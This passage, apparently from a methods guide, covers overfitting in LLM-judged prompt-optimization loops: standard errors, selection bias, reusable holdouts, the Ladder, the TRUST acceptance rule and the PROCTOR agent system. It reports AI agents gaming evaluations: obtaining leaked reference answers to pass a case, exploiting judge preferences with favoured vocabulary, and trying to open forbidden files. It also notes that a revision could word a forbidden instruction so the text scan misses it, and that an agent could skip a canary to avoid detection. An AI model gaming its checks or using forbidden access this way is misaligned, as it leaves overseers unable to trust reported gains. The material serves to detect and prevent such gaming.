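| Test | Judge calls | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 reports, one summary each, marked once | 30 | 0.30 |
| 15 reports, one summary each, marked ten times | 300 | 0.23 |
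| 15 reports, ten summaries each, marked once | 300 | 0.18 |
| 150 reports, one summary each, marked once | 300 | 0.10 |

With 15 reports and one mark each, a gain of 0.3 is only one standard error. Marking every summary ten times helps a little, but it shrinks only the last term of the formula, which contains j. More marks on the same reports can't show how S′ would do on a sixteenth. Adding new reports shrinks all three terms, so it is the best use of 300 judge calls, although it also requires more summaries.

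Lumer and colleagues tried repeated judging in their search for a better research agent. They scored each training and validation report three times and averaged the scores, but the strategies they found did no better on new questions. This is weak evidence because they ran only two searches per setting. It does fit the formula, since the search still had only 24 validation questions.

Variation between whole runs matters when the claim is about the loop rather than one strategy. The gains from Lumer and colleagues' second and third searches both lie outside the interval around the first gain. This doesn't make the interval wrong, because it describes only how the first strategy's gain would vary with other questions. Estimating how gains vary between searches requires running more searches.

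### Comparing strategies case by case

Running both strategies on the same reports keeps differences in difficulty from favoring either strategy. Subtracting one strategy's mark from the other's on each report also makes the comparison more precise.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use such a paired test to compare entries in machine-learning competitions. If u and v are the lists of scores for two entries on the same n cases, the test statistic is

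t = √n × mean(u − v) / sd(u − v)

The standard deviation in the denominator gets smaller as the correlation between the two sets of marks increases. Suppose marks vary across the office's reports with a standard deviation of 1.5 under either strategy, and the two sets have a correlation of 0.7. With 15 reports, the standard error is 0.55 if the sets are treated as unrelated and 0.30 if they are paired.

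For pass/fail results, only the cases that one strategy passes and the other fails are evidence of which is better. Suppose S passes 30 of 50 cases and S′ passes 34. If S′ fixed four cases and broke none, the chance of a result at least this favorable to S′ from two equally good strategies is 1 in 16. If it fixed 20 and broke 16, the chance is 31%. The totals are the same either way, so the office has to keep the results for individual cases.

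Small differences are hard to see even with pairing. Blum and Hardt compared the top entry on one competition's public ranking with the next nine, using 8,400 photos that had not determined the ranking. After they corrected for making nine comparisons, the top entry differed significantly from only two of the nine.

### Why the best of twenty looks better than it is

Suppose the reviser writes twenty strategies that all have a true pass rate of 60%, and the office tests each on 50 cases. Each score has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or 6.9 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the twenty scores averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or about 73%. The office would see a 13-point gain even though the true pass rate had not changed.

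In practice, all twenty strategies run on the same cases, and the errors are correlated. A case that is unusually easy lifts all of them together and doesn't help one to overtake another. If ρ is the correlation between any two strategies' errors, the expected best score is 60% + 13 × √(1 − ρ):

| Correlation of errors | Expected score of the best strategy |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
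| 0.8 | 66% |

Revisions of one prompt tend to pass and fail the same cases, so picking the best one usually inflates its score less than a calculation that assumes independent scores would suggest. A lucky set of test cases can still raise every revision's score, but comparing each revision with the original strategy on the same cases cancels this shared inflation.

Running the winner on fresh cases removes the selection effect. Its expected score there is 60%, because those cases played no part in choosing it. Re-running it on the old 50 cases is not enough. The generator and judge would produce new samples, but a strategy that happens to suit those 50 cases will suit them again. If the office runs the best three strategies on fresh cases and reports the highest score, a smaller selection effect returns.

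The error in estimating the best candidate's score depends less on the number of candidates than on the number of test cases. Blum and Hardt prove that, even when all k candidates are fixed in advance, every estimation method has a worst-case error at least on the order of √(ln(k)/n), where n is the number of cases. Going from 20 candidates to 400 raises this bound by 41%, while quadrupling the cases halves it.

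A search with few candidates can therefore still mislead if it tests them on few cases. The research agent's search produced six revisions, and the winner's gain was 0.123 larger on the 24 validation questions than on the 500 new ones. If gains varied as much across the 24 questions as across the 500, picking the highest scorer of six equally good revisions would overstate its gain by about 0.08. That is two thirds of the gap, and the share would be smaller if the revisions' errors were correlated. Selection is therefore a plausible explanation, as Lumer and colleagues concluded, but some of the gap may come from an unlucky choice of validation questions.

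### How a hidden test set wears out

The office might keep 50 held-out reports that nobody reads, look only at their average mark after each round, and stop when that average peaks. It would still be picking the highest of several noisy averages, so the peak would overstate how good the chosen strategy is, just as the best of twenty does.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack on a competition that shows how much a series of scores can reveal about the hidden answer key. An attacker who knows nothing about the competition's yes-or-no questions submits many sets of random answers, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. Each of these sets matches the key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their slight advantages. With k submissions and n hidden answers, the final score exceeds 50% by on the order of √(k/n). The majority-vote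 answers to questions that didn't count toward the score are still no better than guesses.

Ordinary work, like the office's, usually does much less damage than a deliberate attack on the answer key. When Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating competition, the public scores differed from the scores on separate data by no more than chance would explain. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, cite an analysis of more than a hundred competitions that also found little overfitting. One explanation they cite is that competitors' models make similar predictions, which limits how much overfitting selection can cause. But the photo competition computed its public score from 3,600 photos, while a prompt loop often has only a few dozen cases.

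Prompt searches can overfit. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) reports a deliberately difficult test with made-up labels, in which prompts that reused more validation examples had inflated validation accuracy and poor accuracy on held-out examples. In an easy version, every prompt got everything right on both sets, so choosing among them made no difference.

### The reusable holdout

An evaluator can answer questions about a held-out set while revealing less about its data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) begins with an experiment on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. An analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Because the labels were random, any classifier's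 true accuracy was 50%, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out set because the same set had been used to choose its attributes.

Their remedy, *Thresholdout*, stands between the analyst and the held-out set. For a prompt loop, each query would be a strategy's average score, scaled from 0 to 1. The algorithm needs a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B:

1. Add random noise to T.
2. When a query arrives, stop answering if the budget is used up.
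3. Otherwise, compare the average on the training cases with the average on the held-out cases. Add fresh noise to the threshold for this comparison.
4. If the difference is within the noisy threshold, return the training average.
5. If the difference exceeds it, return the held-out average plus noise, subtract 1 from B, and draw new noise for T.

In step 4 the analyst learns only that the two averages roughly agree, since they could have calculated the training average themselves. They learn more about the held-out set only when a strategy has overfitted to the training cases, and the noise then makes the details less precise.

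Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth until the analyst has overfitted B times. The total number of queries can be exponential in the number of held-out cases, but *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, puts the limit on overfitted queries at roughly the square of the size of the held-out set.

The guarantee is impressive for large datasets but of no use to the office. For 20 queries, a tolerance of 10 percentage points, 95% confidence and a budget of five, the theorem's conditions require about 5.7 million held-out cases. Testing each of the 20 strategies on its own fresh batch would need only 334 cases per batch by a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), or about 6,700 in total. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the proof's settings for direct use. Their experiment used looser ones, with a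 threshold of 0.04, and the algorithm still prevented the overfitting. This shows the idea can work beyond what the proof covers, but the experiment had 10,000 held-out examples.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* answers a narrower question. A competition only has to know the best score so far, so the algorithm stays silent about everything else. They state it for error rates, and for scores it works like this:

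1. Choose a step size, such as two percentage points.
2. Score each new strategy on the held-out cases without revealing the result.
3. If the score beats the last published score by more than the step, publish it, rounded to a multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

With the Ladder, someone who makes many small random changes sees the same score repeatedly and learns almost nothing. If the step is suitable, the published score stays close to the true score of the best strategy so far, with a worst-case error on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test cases. An ordinary leaderboard's error grows with √k under the majority-vote attack, so the Ladder can withstand far more submissions. However, it doesn't give reliable scores for strategies that failed to set a record.

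A version without a fixed step publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired differences. This test is lenient, with a significance level of roughly 15%. Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic because later submissions depend on earlier results.

Running separate searches against the same held-out set weakens the protection it gives. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. An office that ran ten searches and gave each one its own best score on the same held-out reports would be in a similar position to a participant with ten accounts.

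### Recent uses in language-model loops

Bertran and colleagues tested a version of the Ladder that reveals even less, using AI agents that write and revise training code for machine-learning models. After each attempt, the agent learned only whether the new model beat the best so far. On held-out data from all eight datasets, these agents did as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. The exact scores apparently added little because the useful changes were large enough to show up in the yes-or-no feedback.

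One-bit feedback also makes the possible error easy to calculate. If the agent makes at most T attempts, the bound on the j-th record's error is

√[ln(2N/δ)/(2n)]

N is the number of ways to place the first j records among the attempts, and δ is the error probability allotted to the jth record. With 5,000 validation cases and 50 attempts, Bertran and colleagues get 2.4 percentage points for the first record and 4.7 for the seventh. For an office with 50 cases, 20 attempts and up to five records, the same formula gives 23 points for the first and 37 for the fifth. The one-bit rule is sensible at that size and takes little effort, but it can't certify a gain.

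Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, come closer to prompt optimization. Their agents revise their own prompts, memory and workflow for 30 rounds, with 200 validation cases that every round can reuse. Their acceptance rule, TRUST, uses paired differences and bets like those in the always-valid test for judge drift:

1. Draw a validation case, run the current and revised versions on it, and subtract the scores to get D, which lies between −1 and 1. Rescale it to Y = (1 + D)/2.
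2. Multiply a running total, which starts at 1, by 1 + η(Y − u)/u. The stake η is set before seeing Y, and u is the bar the revision has to beat.
3. Accept the revision if the total reaches 1/α. Reject it if the cases run out first.

The threshold is u = (1 − ε)/2 + ζβ. Here ε is the loss the office will tolerate, ζ is the chance that the next draw is a case the loop has already used, and β is a correction for that reuse. The level α is taken from an error budget that covers the whole loop, and a language model allocates that budget across revisions.

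The experiments compared TRUST with the "greedy" rule of keeping anything that scores higher. Across three benchmarks and two models, an average of 46% of the revisions the greedy rule accepted were not improvements, compared with 3% for TRUST. All three benchmarks are scored automatically, so these errors did not come from exploiting a language-model judge. The final gains were much closer, averaging 23.6 points for the greedy rule and 24.8 for TRUST. The greedy rule also accepted about half of the real improvements, while TRUST accepted about one in seven. TRUST's main advantage was steadiness, as the largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 5.0 points under the greedy rule and 0.05 under TRUST.

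Acceptance rules can also be too strict. Two older tests limit the chance of even one false acceptance over the whole loop, and together they accepted only three revisions across all their runs.

TRUST's formal guarantee is weaker than its results. With the settings used in the experiments, it limits the share of accepted revisions that lose ten points or more to 30% on average. It holds only if β is large enough to cover the bias from reuse, and Gao, Qi and Cui have no method for estimating β from data. On one benchmark, the share of accepted revisions that were not improvements fell from 23% without the correction to 10% with β at 0.01 and zero with β at 0.03.

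### What nineteen cases can establish

For the largest suite, Wahi split 100 contract-editing cases into 81 for training and 19 held out, keeping the same proportion of passes and failures in each, and froze the split. The agents that diagnosed failures and wrote revisions never saw the held-out cases, and the loop recorded only their overall pass rate. Optimization raised the training pass rate by 11.1 percentage points and the held-out rate by 10.5. Wahi considers gains this similar unlikely to be a coincidence, but does not claim that the gains generalize in the other suites, whose held-out sets have four to eight cases.

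The gains of 11.1 and 10.5 points are 9 of 81 cases and 2 of 19. A held-out set of 19 can only show gains in steps of about 5.3 points, so 10.5 is the closest possible value to 11.1, and one case more or fewer would have made the two gains look clearly different. Even if the new prompt fixed two held-out cases and broke none, that could be chance, because if two equally good prompts disagreed on two cases, the new one would win both a quarter of the time. A re-run alone could move Wahi's results by a case, so an unlucky first run and a lucky second one could also account for the two-case gain.

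The result is evidence against a large loss on new cases, and it makes pure memorization less likely, but it can't establish a gain of about ten points. If two prompts disagree on 20% of cases, detecting a true gain of 10.5 points with 80% probability takes about 135 cases. More cases of this kind still wouldn't rule out overfitting to the judge, because the same judge scored both parts of the suite.

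Wahi's loop also raises a warning in round k when

training pass rate(k) > training pass rate(k − 1), and held-out pass rate(k) ≤ held-out pass rate(k − 1)

Memorization can make the training score rise while the held-out score stays level or falls, but with a small held-out set this also happens often by chance. If a revision fixes 5% of new cases and breaks 2%, the pass rate on 19 held-out cases will still stay level or fall about half the time. About half of such revisions would therefore trigger the warning if their training scores rose. Several warnings in a row are stronger evidence than one. If the office rejects revisions or stops the loop because of a warning, the held-out cases have become part of the acceptance rule, and the office needs fresh cases to test the final strategy.

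### Correcting the pass rate for the judge's mistakes

More cases reduce noise but leave the judge's errors in place. For a pass/fail judge with known error rates, there is a simple correction. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct outputs that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of wrong outputs that it fails. If A is the true share of correct outputs, then

observed pass rate = sensitivity × A + (1 − specificity) × (1 − A)

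Solving for A gives

A = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose people label a sample of first-round outputs and find that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The judge passes 55% of all outputs. The corrected accuracy is (0.55 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.35/0.7, or 50%.

The formula works as long as the error rates still apply to the outputs being scored. Li notes that existing corrections for imperfect judges treat the judge's error rates as fixed. But specificity depends on both the judge and the wrong outputs. If the loop starts producing wrong answers that look right, the same frozen judge will pass more of them.

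| | First round | Last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Observed pass rate | 55% | 70% |
| Estimate using first-round error rates | 50% | 71% |
| Estimate using current error rates | 50% | 50% |

The pass rate rises by 15 points and the "corrected" accuracy by 21, although the outputs are no more accurate. The correction enlarges the false gain by dividing it by 0.7. An anchor set would not reveal the problem, since the judge still scores old outputs exactly as before.

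In Zhou's arithmetic experiment, the untrained judge's specificity fell from 0.35 on answers produced before training to 0.11 on answers produced after it.

The office therefore has to re-estimate the error rates on outputs from the last rounds. This takes more labels than it might expect, because a weaker judge makes the correction less precise. Suppose engineers label 50 randomly chosen late-round outputs and find 25 correct. Even if the judge has scored an unlimited number of other outputs, the corrected accuracy has a standard error of about 15 points. Estimating the same accuracy directly from the engineers' 50 labels gives a standard error of 7 points.

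## Limiting overfitting, and deciding when to replace the judge

Held-out cases, second judges and blind ratings can reveal overfitting after it has happened. Rules that restrict what the reviser can see and write, or who can accept its work, can make overfitting less likely. None of these rules corrects the judge, so the office eventually has to decide whether to replace it.

### Separate roles in PROCTOR

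Wahi built a detailed set of such rules into PROCTOR, a system that revises prompts for reviewing contracts and code. It divides each round among four agents:

| Agent | What it receives | What it may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orchestrator | Everything | Run the tests, edit files, apply approved revisions |
| Critic | The prompt and the failed training cases | Diagnose the failures, without suggesting new wording |
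| Optimizer | The Critic's diagnosis | Draft a revision |
| Teacher | The draft and the failures it should fix | Approve or reject the draft |

The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher have no tools and begin each round with no memory of earlier ones. No agent can both write a change and apply it, so a bad revision has to get past more than one of them.

The acceptance rule has two stages. Let S be the current prompt and S′ the revised one. M is 1 if the revision passes every mechanical check, T is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and R is the pass rate on the training cases. PROCTOR applies the revision only if

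M = 1 and T = 1

and keeps it only if

R(S′) ≥ R(S)

A revision that fails a mechanical check is rejected, even if the Teacher approves it. The mechanical checks run first because they take almost no compute. In one run with 100 cases, the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher together used about 15,000 tokens, while the evaluation used about 45 million.

The agents in PROCTOR have separate roles, but their judgments aren't necessarily independent, because all of them, including the judge, run on the same family of models. The Teacher may therefore approve a misleading revision for the same reason that the judge rewards it. The Teacher also reads only the text of a revision, so it can't tell how the generator will respond. After a rejection, the Optimizer can try again, up to three times, using the earlier objections. Wahi notes that a draft accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only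 suit the Teacher better.

### Limits on edits and examples

PROCTOR rejects any revision that adds more than one example or edits more than two instructions. The limit on instruction edits rises to five if the Critic has called for a larger restructuring. The limit on examples is stricter because a reviser can overfit by copying a training case into an example. Each example must replace names and dates with placeholders, rebuild the pattern of the case without quoting it, and state the principle behind the right answer. The Teacher also looks for passages of about ten or more words copied from a training case.

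Under these rules, the office's reviser could not use the harbor report as an example. It would have to make up an example about an unnamed structure and add a principle such as "state how many specimens the test covered". If it can't find a principle that the example illustrates, the example probably helps with only one report.

These limits slow memorization, but Wahi notes that they don't cap how much an edit changes the generator's behavior. Even the position of an edit matters. One agent in Wahi's tests had no file access but kept trying to open a reference file, and four cases timed out. A line telling the agent not to do this fixed two of the four when added at the end of the section. Moving nearly the same instruction to the top, with a statement that it took priority, fixed all four, though a limit on the number of edits would treat the two versions the same.

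A limit also has to be the same everywhere in the system. PROCTOR's shared instructions allowed four edits and three examples per revision, but its mechanical checks allowed only two edits and one example. An Optimizer that followed its instructions could therefore have its work rejected.

### Withholding details of the held-out cases

Wahi's loop hides the held-out cases from the agents that write revisions and logs only the overall pass rate. The agents therefore can't copy a held-out answer into the prompt, and a person reading the log can't accidentally pass one on.

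This protection needs enough cases to be useful. Wahi's specification skips the held-out set for suites with fewer than 20 cases, and most of the ten suites are that small. Those suites depend on the mechanical checks and on the Teacher's opinion of whether a revision will generalize. Even with a held-out set, the pass rate reveals a little about the hidden cases each time someone acts on it, which is the problem that reusable holdouts address. Hiding the cases also doesn't stop a revision that exploits the judge.

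### Mechanical checks and the thirteen rejections

PROCTOR counts edits and examples, checks the output format, and scans each revision for instructions to use outside files or tools. A persuasive explanation can't change the result of these checks, but the checks can catch only what their author anticipated. For example, a revision could word a forbidden instruction in a way the scan doesn't detect.

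Wahi reports 13 rejections or reversions in about fifty rounds:

| Event | Number | How it came to light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pass rate fell | 6 | Re-running the cases |
| The revision told the agent to use files or commands | 3 | Text scan |
| The revision added too many examples | 2 | Example count |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 | Human audit |
| An agent passed an unpassable case | 1 | The unpassable case itself |

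Wahi describes all 13 as bad changes that the system stopped, but the details support a smaller number. In the placeholder incident, the prototype's acceptance rule promoted the broken prompt, and a person found it later. The mismatch between PROCTOR's two sets of limits could explain both revisions with too many examples, so they are weak evidence that the limit prevented memorization. The six drops in pass rate are real catches, but any loop that re-runs its cases and rejects revisions that score worse would have caught them too. The three caught by the text scan are the clearest evidence that the extra checks help.

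None of the 13 events shows PROCTOR stopping a revision that raised the score by exploiting the judge. The preamble of favored vocabulary described earlier could be added in a single edit that contains no examples and doesn't mention files. That edit would pass the mechanical checks and the re-run, so only the Teacher could reject it.

Wahi lists three of eleven observed failure types as having no mechanical remedy. One is a judge that ranks problems in the wrong order. In a contract review, an agent correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term, and the judge failed the agent for not flagging a stray semicolon instead.

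Wahi did not run a controlled comparison of PROCTOR with and without its protections, and leaves the system's performance against an ordinary optimizer to a companion paper. The record therefore shows which events occurred, but not how much the protections improved the final prompts or how many good revisions they blocked. The 100-case run triggered none of the protections.

### Test cases that no honest answer can pass

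One contract suite contained a faulty case whose reference answer treated an ordinary period as a serious violation. No sensible review would give that answer, but the agents that had obtained the reference answers passed the case. Wahi now plants such cases and calls them *canaries*, after the security practice of planting a password that nobody has a reason to use. A perfect score on a suite with a canary triggers an audit.

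The office could add a made-up caveat to one report's reference answers, such as "the west stair was closed during testing". If a summary includes that caveat, the answers have probably leaked. Unlike a text scan, this check works even if the office doesn't know how they leaked. The office should keep this canary case out of the cases the reviser reads, because the reviser might otherwise write a rule to make the generator pass it. It should also leave the case out of the average mark.

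A canary detects access to answers but doesn't detect the judge's own preferences. An agent could also avoid detection by taking most of the answers and skipping the canary. Wahi has not seen this happen but doesn't rule it out.

### Stopping on independent evidence

PROCTOR stops after three rounds without an improvement in the training pass rate. This saves money but provides little protection against overfitting, because the stopping rule depends on the judge's marks. If each round raises the pass rate, the loop continues even if quality is falling, as it did in the five-output example.

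An independent stopping rule uses evidence that doesn't come from the judge. For example, the office could continue only if the newest summaries beat the previous round's on more than half of 20 blind comparisons. If raters prefer the new summaries 60% of the time, this rule will stop the loop by mistake in about 24% of cases. If the new summaries are no better, it will let the loop continue in 41% of cases. Stopping too soon usually does less harm than continuing too long, since the office can resume from a stored strategy after collecting more ratings. The final strategy still needs a fresh check, because the ratings helped select it.

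### Panels of judges

Another way to limit overfitting is to replace the single judge with a panel and average the marks. If only one of three judges adds 0.4 marks for a sentence about limitations, averaging reduces the bonus to 0.13, but if all three add it, the full 0.4 remains.

The benefit is smaller when the judges make the same mistakes. Averaging divides the variance of judge error by the panel's effective number of independent judges, given by the earlier formula. In the earlier choice between drafts, quality had a standard deviation of 0.4 marks and judge error 0.3, so 64% of a winning draft's advantage was real with one judge. The table shows how that share changes with a panel, using the correlation of 0.391 from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

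| Judges | Real share if errors are independent | Real share if errors correlate at 0.391 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 84% | 75% |
| 9 | 94% | 79% |
| No limit | 100% | 82% |

The figures are only illustrative, and a panel inside a loop could do worse, because the loop would favor the mistakes its judges share.

Choosing the right judges can matter more than adding judges. In the same study, the correlation between pairs of judges ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. Two judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones at the lowest correlation and about 1.2 at the highest. Yang and colleagues found that mixing model families did not make errors independent when the judges shared a prompt. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, model family made a measurable difference on one dataset, but ten judges there were still worth only 3.36 independent ones.

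A panel can also make weak evidence look strong. Ten judges who each compare the same 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, but the votes on each pair are correlated. At the average correlation of 0.206 in that study, treating the votes as independent would make the standard error about 1.7 times too small. The office should count each report once, however many judges mark it.

In the legal experiment described earlier, a loop used the lowest mark from a panel of judges, and the strategy still lost points with the strict judge. If the office tries a panel, it should keep at least one judge off it to serve as the second judge.

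### Why a judge shouldn't stay frozen forever

Besides keeping its original mistakes, a frozen judge may become less accurate as the outputs change.

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of accuracy for models trained specifically to judge. They trained three models with each of three methods, which produced nine judges. Each judge had to pick the correct answer to a mathematics problem from a pair, one correct and one incorrect, written by the same generator. The older, weaker generators solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the newer, stronger ones solved 42% to 50%.

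All nine judges trained on answers from the older, weaker generators were less accurate on answers from the newer, stronger ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The second comparison is better evidence that the judges had become outdated, because it tests both versions of a judge on the same answers. Eight of the nine judges trained on the newer answers did worse on the older ones, so judges generally did best on the kind of answers they had trained on. This doesn't fit the explanation that stronger generators' answers are simply harder to judge.

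In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were also less accurate on questions missing from their training data than on new answers to questions they had seen in training. The largest drop was 10.2 points.

These results apply to the office only by analogy, because its judge is a general-purpose model with a prompt, and its generator stays the same while the strategy changes. But if the office checked the judge only on the first summaries, it has the same reason to check again once the summaries look different.

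The office may also change its mind about what a good summary is. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced developers write checks for a model that picked out well-known people and things from tweets. Five of them added criteria or reinterpreted old ones as they graded more outputs, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Two developers began by failing any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, then decided to pass outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. Another was unsure whether a name taken from a hashtag should count and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

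Criteria drift is a problem for anyone who writes a rubric once and assumes it is complete. Two developers found it useful to grade some outputs before choosing criteria, and another wished the tool had required everyone to look at 20 examples first. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because people adapted them to the outputs they were seeing. Each developer used the tool for at most 40 minutes, so the study can't show whether the criteria would have settled after several days.

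Changing a criterion can also lower the standard. A developer who accepts "most" instead of "all" may have discovered what the task needs, or may have become used to the model's mistakes. Changing a criterion halfway through a loop is a form of judge drift, so the office should apply the new criterion to the old summaries as well.

### Why rewriting the judge may not fix it

Wahi spent six rounds rewriting the rubric of a code-quality judge to bring its scores closer to the reference scores for 54 codebases, but this didn't work well. The number of exact matches in the table is calculated from the reported percentages.

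| Round | Change | Exact matches | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | A maximum score for code with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to reason through checks | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | A maximum score for another kind of leak | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

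The sixth change did not alter the rubric. A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so an explanation written after the score cannot affect the score. Wahi concludes that changing what a judge can do works better than asking it to behave differently.

The evidence for that conclusion is modest. The last change produced five more exact matches than round five, but only three more than the original rubric. Each result came from a single run, and a model produced most of the reference scores. The lower average error makes the improvement more convincing, but Wahi used judges from only one model family and considers testing others the most valuable next step.

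A repaired judge can also overfit to the labels used to repair it. The earlier drop in agreement, from 80% on Wahi's tuning codebases to 51.9% on the full set, suggests this risk. The office should therefore compare the old and new judges on labels that weren't used in the repair.

A rubric with several criteria can also give the optimizer vaguer advice. In *When Gradients Collide* (2026), an optimizer used critiques to rewrite a judge's instructions for scoring summaries. With a DeepSeek model, critiques that dealt with one criterion at a time had an average specificity score of 8.78, while those that combined criteria averaged 4.25.

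Other projects have had more success rewriting the judge's prompt, so Wahi's failure on one task is no reason to assume that it never works. *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports consistent gains across four datasets from rewriting the prompts of judges that can assess images. Its method matched or beat rivals such as OPRO and ProTeGi, and usually settled within five rounds.

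Structural changes have limits too. Commit-first judging can pass on the judge's own wrong answer. Wahi also proposes splitting the judge into four roles: one lists the facts, two argue for and against a high score, and the last decides. A confirmed serious leak would automatically cap the robustness score at 2 out of 5. Wahi has not tested this design, which would need four model calls instead of one.

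### Replacing the judge between series

The office can get most of the benefit of freezing the judge without keeping the same one forever. It can divide the work into *series* of rounds, much like Iacob and colleagues' epochs, and change the judge only between series. It might plan five rounds per series and write down beforehand what would justify a replacement.

Good reasons to replace the judge include growing disagreement with engineers about recent summaries, a new criterion the engineers have agreed on, marks now too similar to separate good summaries from bad ones, and the provider withdrawing the model. A score that has stopped rising is not a good reason by itself, because the strategy may have reached its limit. An office that tries new judges until the score rises again is choosing a judge for the scores it gives rather than how well it judges.

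The replacement then takes six steps:

1. Finish the series with the old judge, while keeping a list of its suspected mistakes. If a mistake is too serious to leave in place, end the series early.
2. Have engineers label a sample of summaries from both the first and the latest rounds, without seeing which is which.
3. Compare the old judge and the candidate on those labels, and audit the candidate as described earlier.
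4. Replace the judge only if the candidate is better on the latest summaries and still acceptable on the first ones.
5. Have the new judge re-score the stored summaries from every strategy that the office might continue from, including the original.
6. Choose the starting strategy for the next series, record its new score as the baseline, and freeze the new judge.

The fourth step doesn't assume that a newer judge is better at everything, but there is some reason for optimism. In tests by Singh and colleagues, judges trained on newer answers did between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better on old answers than the older judges. Training the old judges further on newer answers, instead of starting again, reduced their loss of accuracy on the newer answers for all three models tested. More accurate judges can also be less biased. Among eight judges tested by Yang and colleagues, the more accurate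 ones generally changed their verdicts less often when the order of the answers changed.

An example shows why the fifth step is necessary:

| | Old judge | New judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original summaries | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| End of the first series | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| End of the second series | Not scored | 6.0 |

The new judge's marks for the original and final summaries show a gain of 0.5. The second series accounts for 0.4 of that, so the first series gained only 0.1 on the new judge's scale. The office's recorded scores, 6.0 at the start and 6.0 at the end, don't show the gain because they came from different judges. Adding the recorded gains from the two series, 0.3 + 0.4, gives 0.7, but that also mixes the two scales.

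A new baseline makes results within the next series comparable, but the new judge has its own flaws, and the loop will start adapting to them. The second judge that checks the gains should therefore stay outside the loop in every series. If the office makes it the main judge, the checks will need a different one.
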